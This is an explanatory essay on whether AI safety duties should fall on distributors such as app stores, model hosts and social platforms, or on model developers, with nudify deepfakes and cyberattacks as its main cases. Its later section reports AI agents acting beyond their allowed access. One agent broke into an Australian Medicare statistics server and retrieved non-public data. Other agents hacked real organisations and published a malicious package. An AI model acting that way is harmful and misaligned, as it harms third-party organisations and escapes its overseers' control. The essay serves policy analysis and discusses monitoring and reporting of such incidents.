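# Placing AI safety duties on distributors rather than model developers

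## The companies between an AI model and its users

An AI model rarely reaches the public directly from the company that trained it. Other companies host it for download, build it into apps, list and sell those apps, and carry the images and text it produces. A government that wants to prevent harm from AI therefore has to decide which companies to regulate. It can place safety duties on the *developer*, which trains the model and chooses its safeguards, or on *distributors*. Distributors here are companies that carry AI tools or their output to the public without having trained the model, such as app stores, model-hosting sites, social platforms, and search engines. A *service provider* falls between the two because it offers users an AI tool that may be built on its own model or someone else's.

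China, the European Union and the United States all regulate several of these layers, and none of them puts duties on distributors alone. The dispute is about which layers to emphasize, and it centers on which companies can detect a harm and which can stop it. These are often different companies, as following one harmful image from start to finish shows.

### One image, from training to feed

The image is a fake nude of a real woman. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology behind such abuse, from training data to payment services. The route below is simple.

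The developer of an image model holds the training data, its own test results and the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. It can remove nude pictures from the data, train the model to refuse certain requests, retrain it if it tests poorly, or keep the weights private. The choice of training data can limit what a model produces. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women. But the developer makes these choices before anyone has used the model, so it can't know who will make a fake nude or who will be shown in it.

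Next, the developer posts the weights on a model host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where anyone can download them. Hobbyists then train the model a little further on photographs of one person and upload the result as a new variant. The host holds the files, their names, tags and descriptions, the uploader's account and the download counts, and it can refuse or delete a listing. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used this kind of listing data to identify almost 35,000 downloadable variants aimed at real people, without using any of the models to make an image. The host can't see what people do with a model after downloading it, and deleting a listing doesn't remove copies posted elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that 63% of the models users shared on the forum 4chan had disappeared from their original host at least once and were still available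 through other links.

An app maker now builds a tool on the model, and the user uploads a photo and gets back a nude. This service provider holds the photo, the prompt (the user's instruction), the output, the account and usually the payment details. It can refuse the request, filter the output or suspend the user. A company with a general-purpose chatbot has reasons to do all of that. The maker of a nudify app, a tool sold for making fake nudes of real people, has none, because those images are its product. So the company with the best view of the abuse may be the one least inclined to act on it. Tracing the tool back to the model's developer is also hard because, as Ding and colleagues point out, nudify apps advertise their use of generative AI without naming the underlying model.

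The app maker submits its tool to an app store, which reviews apps, lists them and often takes payment for them. The store has the app's name, description, screenshots, age rating, reviews and download figures. It can test, reject or delist the app. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudify apps in early 2026 after press coverage. The store doesn't normally see what users upload or what the app produces, and the maker of a nudify tool can describe it as a photo editor.

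Many of these tools run as websites rather than app-store apps. Search engines and advertising platforms lead people to the sites, and cloud companies keep them running. An audit of 85 nudify sites by the publication Indicator, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. These companies may know very little about any particular picture but still have a lot of power over the site. Mr. Deepfakes, a fake-pornography site with more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a supplier it described as critical permanently cut off its service.

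Then the user makes the picture and posts it on a social platform. The platform has the finished image, the caption, the account, any reports from other people, and any machine-readable mark the generating tool left in the file. It can label the image as AI-made, remove it, or close the account. It doesn't have the prompt or the original photo, and it can't tell from the image whether the woman consented. Often it learns of the problem only because she finds the picture and complains. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) count this dependence on victims' reports among the main failings of the current EU rules.

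The recommender system comes last. This software selects and ranks what each user of a platform sees. The platform usually runs it, but it uses different information: who viewed the post, for how long, and who shared it. The company can rank the image down or stop recommending it, which limits how many people see it but doesn't remove the copy on the user's phone. Viewing figures alone also don't distinguish a fake nude from any other post that is suddenly popular.

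Harm gets easier to see along this route, but a company can see a picture only after it has been made. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe a similar split in AI supply chains generally in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study that Microsoft helped to fund. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how people will use them, while users know the use but may not know about the failures. They conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it answerable for things it doesn't know about or control.

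### When one company fills several roles

That conclusion assumes that the companies in the chain are separate, which is not always true. In late December 2025, users of the social platform X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results in the replies, reaching a rate of more than 6,700 images an hour. xAI trained the model, ran the chatbot and owned the platform. It had the weights, the prompts, the finished images and the viewing figures, and could have stepped in at any of those points.

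On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through the Grok chatbot to paying subscribers. Journalists soon found that free users could still use the same model through the Grok website, the Grok app and other parts of X. NBC News reported in April that Apple, a separate distributor, had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store. When one firm both develops and distributes a model, it matters less which layer carries the duty, since the same people would have to comply either way. An outside distributor is then a more important check, because the firm doesn't control it.

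Google trains the Gemini models and also runs an app store, a search engine and a payment service. The Indicator audit found Google's sign-in button on 53 of the 85 nudify sites. A law that distinguishes developers from distributors would apply to Google as both.

### When the model runs at home

Users can bypass the app with an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machine. Every request to a closed model passes through an interface that the developer controls, but Hawkins and colleagues explain that users can run and alter an open-weight model without the developer's oversight and leave off any filters that came with it. Making a variant for one particular person takes as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

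When a user downloads a model and runs it himself, few companies are left that could intervene. No service provider can read the prompt, and no app store can delist the tool. The model host could act before the download, and a social platform can act if the user posts the picture. If he only shows it to a classmate on his own phone, no company sees it. The remaining protections are the criminal law and whatever the developer did before releasing the weights.

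### Duty, liability and immunity

Laws can act on any of these companies in three quite different ways.

A **duty** sets out in advance what a company must do. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law whose platform rules took effect in May 2026, requires a platform to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report that it was posted without consent. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a platform that doesn't comply, whether or not the victim sues.

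**Liability** makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Suppose a kettle explodes and burns its owner. Under product liability law, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026), everyone in the chain of commerce is liable to the injured person, and the court lets them sort out who ultimately pays. This is harder to do with AI. The supplier of a component that isn't defective usually escapes liability for the finished product, but that rule depends on the component staying separate within the product. Once an app maker has trained a model further, nobody can cleanly separate the developer's part from the app maker's. Courts would have to work out who changed what and whether the change caused the harm, which is slow and expensive.

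**Immunity** bars a legal claim against whoever holds it. If a man libels his neighbour on a social platform, she can sue him, but Section 230, a US statute, generally stops her from suing the platform over his post.

One company can be subject to more than one of these rules. The platform that is immune from the neighbour's claim must still take down a reported fake nude within 48 hours.

### Other meanings of "distributor"

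The EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a distributor more narrowly, as a company in the supply chain, other than the system's provider or importer, that makes an AI system available on the EU market. *Article 24* gives distributors duties only for "high-risk" systems, a class that covers listed sensitive uses, such as access to education, and safety components of regulated products. Before supplying such a system, a distributor must check that it carries the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU requirements) and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions. If the distributor has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must not supply it. If it has already done so, it must make sure that someone corrects, withdraws or recalls the system. These duties suit a reseller of exam-marking software but have little to do with a social platform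 carrying a fake nude. They start in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for the product-related systems.

In older American law, "distributor" covered booksellers and newsstands. They were liable for a libel in something they sold only if they knew, or had reason to know, about it. A publisher could be liable without that knowledge.

### Several layers at once

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover the services that generate content, the app stores that list those services and the platforms that distribute the content.

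American law is more scattered. The federal rule on fake nudes applies to platforms. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on the subject and found that only five explicitly target technology companies, while the vast majority target the individuals who make, request or share the images. Even those five cover different kinds of companies. California requires social platforms to give users an accessible way to report such images, while Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards. A Minnesota law passed in May 2026, after that count, applies to whoever controls the nudify tool.

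*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act divides obligations among the providers of models, the providers of systems built on them and the "deployers" who use those systems. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, governs online platforms and places its heaviest duties on the largest. The newest rule is a ban on nudify tools, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act. It forbids providers, including both developers and service providers, from marketing a system that is intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. When users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective steps, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. The regulation gives open-source releases as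 an example. The ban on using a system this way applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so the user in the story above is a matter for other laws.

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudify sites were still online that day. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the ten leading sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU, and the only one that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. One day is far too little time to judge the ban. The European Commission, which enforces much of EU digital law, had also already turned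 to distributors, sending Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they were preventing the spread of nudify tools.

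## The case for placing duties on distributors

The European Commission's requests to Apple, Google and Meta follow an old legal strategy. When a wrongdoer is hard to reach, the state puts pressure on someone the wrongdoer depends on. For example, a company that wants to sell shares using false accounts needs an accountant to approve them, and the accountant can stop the fraud by refusing, before it reaches a court.

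In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should penalize people who might be able to prevent a wrong but are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries. Lawyers call this *gatekeeper liability*. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. A gatekeeper withholds a service that the wrongdoer needs, unlike a whistleblower, who only reports the wrong. Kraakman noted that such liability usually supplements penalties on the wrongdoers rather than replacing them.

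### When gatekeepers work

Kraakman thought the strategy would succeed only under four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers don't deter it.
2. Gatekeepers don't have enough reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
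4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A new penalty on accountants for helping fraudsters adds little if prison already deters the fraudsters or if accountants already refuse to help them. One accountant's refusal achieves nothing if the fraudster can hire a less strict one. And if accountants have to recheck every invoice, honest clients will pay heavily for it.

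*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) traces online platforms' legal immunity in the United States to a belief among courts and legislatures that liability would chill innovation and that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily. The paper argues that this economic case needs updating, partly because many of the harms reach beyond the platform. With nudify apps, for example, the customer is the person making the picture, and the woman in it may never have heard of the app. She can't take her business elsewhere, so the app store loses little by ignoring her until journalists or a regulator take an interest.

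### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

A distributor could meet all four conditions and still be a worse choice than the developer. Comparing the two requires the idea of the *least-cost avoider*, which comes from the 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* by the American judge and law professor Guido Calabresi. Looking back on the book in *Neologisms Revisited*, Calabresi (2005) listed four functions of accident law, the first of which was to reduce the sum of accident costs and safety costs. By that measure, spending $10 to prevent $6 of harm leaves society worse off.

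Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, reasoned that for efficiency the law should put the cost of an accident or of pollution on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, who may not be the party most people would blame. In an early article, Calabresi asked why everyone treats a collision between a car and a pedestrian as a cost of driving rather than a cost of walking, since it takes both. A fake nude similarly takes a model, a tool built on it, some way of finding the tool, and a user. Each contributes to the harm, but preventing it may be much cheaper at one point than at another.

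Often nobody knows who can prevent a harm most cheaply. Calabresi and Melamed argue that its cost should then fall on whoever can most easily get that person or company to act. This supports placing duties on app stores. A store has a contract with every app maker it lists, so even if it is the wrong party to provide a safeguard, it can make the safeguard a condition of listing, and the app maker can then choose a model that has it. The developer of an open-weight model may not even know who has built on it.

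Besides efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed count the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as grounds for the choice. Someone could accept that a store is the cheapest place to stop a harm and still think the company profiting from the model should pay for it.

### What the model doesn't know

The best-known AI version of the argument comes from *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on how someone uses it, and that the model doesn't have this information. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

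The main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and ask the reader to click a link, as many legitimate emails do. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't have to show the model. A developer who wanted its model never to write a phishing email would have to stop it from writing emails at all. An email provider has an easier job because it can scan the finished message and check the link against a list of known malicious addresses.

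Similarly, even if a developer trained a model to refuse every request to write something false, much of the disinformation problem would remain. A propagandist could ask the model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

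*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concludes that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream, meaning at the points where attackers put a model's output to use. It acknowledges that safeguards in models reduce harmful and biased outputs and hinder casual misuse. But it predicts that these safeguards will be either too strict, blocking useful work, or too weak to stop a determined attacker who splits a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces.

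In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) extend their argument to restrictions on what developers may release, objecting that these rely on a single chokepoint. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones, so a restriction would work only for a short time. They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For bioweapons, this includes better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials and tracking access to dangerous ones, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. They accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that the US government has a poor record on the patient work resilience requires.

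### Downstream of the model is not always a distributor

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for downstream defences supports duties on distributors only indirectly. Some of the defences they describe, such as an email provider's filters, do belong to distributors in the broad sense. Others belong to organizations that don't distribute AI, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA and hospitals that need better computer security. Their 2026 essay calls mostly for public investment and coordination, and doesn't propose fining app stores.

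The 2024 essay does propose one duty, citing the least-cost avoider principle: anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. For a closed model, the host is often the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to spot a bad actor afterwards, from an account's hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives. So even on their view, the company that runs the model has some of the most useful information.

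Distributors often lack the context needed to judge fake nudes, just as models do. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their argument, a type of content that a model should refuse to make. They later corrected this because a model can't know whether the person in the picture agreed. A social platform can't know that from the finished image either. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off that many developers accept, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd. This favours acting at the developer level, since a blunt rule can work well in the model if the lawful uses it blocks have little value. They still treat AI-made child sexual abuse material as a true exception because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

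*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, rejects blanket statements in either direction. It argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that choosing between them takes care. That seems right, and the phishing example is becoming less clear-cut. A model asked to write one email has very little context, but an AI agent asked to run the whole campaign, from picking the targets to using the stolen passwords, would have most of the missing context. The attacker could still divide the work between several agents or accounts, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that giving models more access to personal information creates security risks of its own. Even so, the argument from missing context is strongest when the model does only a small part of the job.

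### A few gates and many app makers

The practical case for placing duties on distributors is that they are easier to hold to account than the makers of harmful apps. Apple and Google run the main app stores on most phones outside China, and a handful of companies run the largest social platforms. These companies have offices, assets and lawyers, and a court can fine them. The makers of harmful apps are numerous, often anonymous and often abroad, so a regulator that has to pursue each one separately may close one site while another opens.

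Distributors can also act quickly. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. None of this required identifying and prosecuting the users who had posted there.

Governments already require large companies outside AI to police other businesses. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* gives Facebook's oversight of app developers as one example. The large companies must write contracts that let them inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. This is a cheap way for a regulator with a small staff to get inspectors. Van Loo also warns that a poorly designed system gives private companies broad, unaccountable authority.

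A duty on a store also works whichever model the app uses. An app maker can switch models without changing anything the user sees. If the law bans a particular model or requires its developer to add a filter, the app maker can move to a model from a less careful developer. The store can test what the app does without knowing about the switch, and refuse to list it if it undresses people in photos.

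### Working out whether a duty is worth it

A simple formula brings these arguments together:

Net benefit of a duty = H × s × e − C

H is the total harm from some misuse of AI, s is the share of that harm that passes through the regulated layer, and e is the fraction of that share that the duty stops, after allowing for people who get around it. C is the cost of the duty, including the cost of wrongly blocking lawful apps or posts.

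Suppose a type of misuse does $1,000,000 of harm a year (an invented figure), and a legislature is choosing between a filter in the model and screening by app stores.

| Duty | s | e | C | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model filter, half the harm passes through it | 0.5 | 0.6 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Store screening, half the harm passes through it | 0.5 | 0.4 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Model filter, all the harm passes through it | 1.0 | 0.6 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
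| Store screening, a tenth of the harm passes through it | 0.1 | 0.4 | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

In the first two rows, the filter stops more of the misuse that reaches it than store screening does, but it costs six times as much. The filter prevents $300,000 of harm and costs $300,000, so it only breaks even. Store screening prevents $200,000 of harm and costs $50,000, for a net benefit of $150,000. Supporters of distributor duties have this situation in mind. For example, half the misuse might come from open-weight models without the filter, while half depends on apps that people find in a store.

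The last two rows change only the share of harm passing through each layer, and this reverses the answer. The filter would cover all the misuse if it all came from closed models that had the filter. Store screening would cover a tenth if most of the tools were websites. With these costs, store screening breaks even when 12.5% of the harm passes through stores, and the filter breaks even at 50%. A cheap duty can therefore be worth having at a layer that catches little of the harm, as long as the share passing through that layer is above the break-even point.

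A legislature could also impose both duties. If the same half of the harm passes through both layers, and the store catches 40% of whatever the filter misses, the two duties together prevent $380,000 of harm and cost $350,000. The net benefit is $30,000, well below the $150,000 from store screening alone. The money spent on the filter would mostly go toward stopping harm that the store could have stopped for less. The combination could easily be better than either duty alone if the filter were cheaper or the type of harm rarely passed through stores.

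The formula adds harms together without accounting for who bears them. A fake nude harms the woman it depicts, while a mistaken removal may harm the maker of a lawful photo editor, and the total doesn't settle whether that is fair. The formula also treats e as fixed, although e could fall over time as app makers learn how to pass a store's tests.

### Would an app store meet Kraakman's conditions?

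Direct penalties look too weak to deter the makers of nudify apps. Many makers are anonymous or out of reach of enforcement, and the business can be worth the risk. App stores also lack a strong enough reason to act on their own, since they can earn a commission on the apps' sales. The removals in early 2026 came after press coverage, so bad publicity evidently matters to Apple and Google, but it only helps once somebody has found the apps and written about them.

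An app store can also detect a harmful tool fairly easily when the tool has one obvious purpose. The store already reviews apps before listing them, and a reviewer can upload a test photograph and check the result. Detection is harder with a general chatbot or image editor, which may produce a harmful picture only after a particular instruction, or may change its behaviour after the review. The store might then suspect a problem but lack the evidence to justify removing the app.

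A lighter duty could help in such cases. In finance, Gadinis and Mangels proposed requiring gatekeepers to tell a regulator when they suspect a client of wrongdoing, without requiring them to do more to stop the client. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this duty would supplement existing liability. A store with a similar duty could report what it knew about a suspicious photo editor and leave the regulator to seek evidence from the app maker.

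A store can reliably keep an app out of its own listings, but wrongdoers have alternatives. The maker can offer the same tool as a website that opens in the phone's browser, and a more determined user can run an open-weight model at home. Removing the listing still has some value, because it closes a convenient route and probably costs the tool some casual users. But it isn't the reliable prevention that Kraakman asked for, except with a tool that really needs to be an app.

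### Would a social platform?

The case for placing duties on a social platform depends more on the harm. Criminal penalties may deter a schoolboy who posts a fake nude of a classmate under his own name, if he knows about them, but they do much less to deter a foreign operation running thousands of false accounts. The platform's own incentives are mixed, since shocking posts can attract both viewers and complaints from advertisers. Kraakman's theory also assumes that the gatekeeper is a third party, which X was not in the Grok case.

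Social platforms can limit harm most effectively when the wrongdoer needs a large audience. Losing access to a big platform, or reach on it, is a setback for a propagandist who wants to reach millions of people, because a small forum can't easily replace it. It is also a setback for a fraudster who needs a steady supply of new victims. It matters little to someone who wants to humiliate one classmate, because a group chat is enough.

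Platforms have the most difficulty with affordable detection. An app store can test a product before listing it, but a platform receives a constant stream of posts, many of which are harmful only because of facts that aren't in the post. Reed and colleagues draw on work by Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold a company accountable only if it knows about the risk and can control it. A platform can nearly always control the risk, since it can delete any post within seconds, but it often doesn't know about a fake nude until the victim complains.

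## The case for placing duties on model developers

A social platform can at least delete a fake nude once the victim complains, but no platform has anything to delete when a criminal uses an AI model to break into a company's network. The attacker sends instructions to the model, and the model sends commands to the company's computers. An app store may list the chatbot the attacker used, but it doesn't see the conversation, and removing a chatbot with millions of lawful users because of one attack would be clearly disproportionate.

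People who want duties on developers point first to harms that distributors would never see or could not recognize. Their main examples are cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, harm from models used inside the developer's own company, and AI agents that cause damage without being instructed to.

### What a developer can change

A model's developer chooses its training data and safeguards and can test it for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas distributors get involved only once there is a product to distribute. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call model developers a sensible place for regulators to start because they generally have the resources and can take effective measures.

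A fix at this level also travels further. Suppose 1,000 apps send their requests to the same closed model, and the developer discovers that the model will write working ransomware. It can retrain the model or add a filter once, and all 1,000 apps get the change. An app store would have to test the apps one by one, usually without knowing which model each of them runs on. (Mistakes travel just as far. An overcautious filter would break lawful security tools in all 1,000 apps.)

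The developer can also see prompts, outputs, the commands an agent issues and the account behind them on services it runs itself. This gives it a much better view of a cyberattack in progress than any store or platform has. However, if another company's app sends the request, the developer may know who made the app but not who is using it. When a cloud company runs the model for its own customers, the developer may not see the prompts at all.

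The missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a problem here too, since the owner of a piece of software and a thief might ask about its flaws in identical words. Developers can partly address this by giving the most capable tools only to security firms whose identity they have verified, but this is practical only for a few high-risk abilities.

### Cyberattacks

The best recent evidence on cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports results for two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated network.

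Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that guards individual machines. AISI didn't plant a way in. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. AISI told the model to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator account and gave it no other help.

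GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

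The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and 15 hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed by a competent security team. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The simulated company kept everything on its own premises, whereas most real organizations use cloud services.

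AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do with either model after defeating the safeguards or stealing the weights, not what a member of the public could do. This matters to supporters of developer duties because, if a model can get through a hardened network with $168 of computing, a great deal depends on how well OpenAI maintains its safeguards and protects the weights, and no distributor can do either job.

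The security company Irregular found clearer limits when it tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Open-weight models weaken this argument, because an attacker can avoid a closed model's safeguards by waiting for an open one to catch up. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, open-weight models trailed the best models at cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. AISI later measured a narrower gap, but warned that its measurements could not be used to predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in capability.

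Kapoor and Narayanan object that restricting closed models gains only a little time. Even a few months could help a lot, though, if software makers use them to find and fix flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. For an open-weight model, the developer's duty has to apply before release.

### Biological weapons

Someone trying to make a dangerous virus has no reason to list an app in a store or post the results online. But the model's developer can leave some material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, and look for suspicious patterns in users' questions.

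It is much less clear how much today's models add to the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic material. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet.

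Of the people with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of those differences was significant either. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

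This trial is evidence against the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could help a beginner make a bioweapon. But the percentages work out to only nine people who finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't test trained biologists or the much stronger models released since. The case for developer duties here rests mainly on how much harm a single success would do, and only weakly on measured help from AI.

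### Models inside the developer's own company

A model can cause harm before its developer releases it to anyone. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the break-in happened during internal training and evaluation.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Someone at OpenAI had asked an agent that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that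 the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

No app store, model host or social platform was involved in this incident, so a law aimed only at distributors would not have applied to anyone involved. OpenAI could have cut the agent off from the open internet, restricted the sites it could reach, or monitored its activity.

The same case shows that a developer can have access to the information without looking at it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next afternoon.

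An intrusion at Hugging Face, the model host, had happened in a similar way. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government intelligence agency, traced it to OpenAI tests that combined GPT-5.6 Sol with an internal prototype. People cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI. Clearwater Security (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had detected the attack itself. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed that three of its models had also broken into real organizations after a badly configured test gave them internet access. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

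The victim detected the Hugging Face attack before the developer did, and critics can fairly cite this as a reason to spend on ordinary computer security. It also weakens any claim that developers will voluntarily use their better view of their own agents. A legal duty to monitor internal agents and report their break-ins by a deadline addresses that weakness, and victims can't be expected to catch every attack.

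### Three laws already on the books

The European Union, California and New York have each put duties on the developers of the most capable models. All three decide which models are covered partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who it covers** | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million |
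| **Main duties** | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model and its hardware | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework; file disclosures with a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| **Serious incidents** | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours |
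| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **Status in December 2026** | Applies since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means a large-scale danger arising from the most capable models. Article 55 requires developers to reduce these risks as well as describe them. The Act exempts most open-source models from its documentation requirements for general-purpose models, but Article 55 still applies to open-source models that pose systemic risk.

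The article is short, and most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity. They worry that leaving so much to company discretion, and to standards that industry helps write, could weaken the rules.

SB 53 is mostly a transparency law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that its model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The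 developer must then follow the framework. California leaves the safety standard to the developer, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the text close to California's law. The main practical difference is New York's shorter reporting deadline.

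These laws may not cover incidents like the Medicare breach. SB 53 requires large developers to regularly send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but its 15-day reporting deadline applies only to "critical safety incidents". These include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that quietly reads non-public files on a statistics server would probably not meet this definition or New York's similar one. In the EU, a recital to the AI Act suggests that a model used purely for internal processes usually doesn't count as being on the market, so it is doubtful how far Article 55 applies to unreleased models.

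### The bills before Congress

Many groups think transparency alone is not enough. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluations before a company deploys a model publicly or internally. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

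Three bills, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, would go some way towards placing duties on model developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

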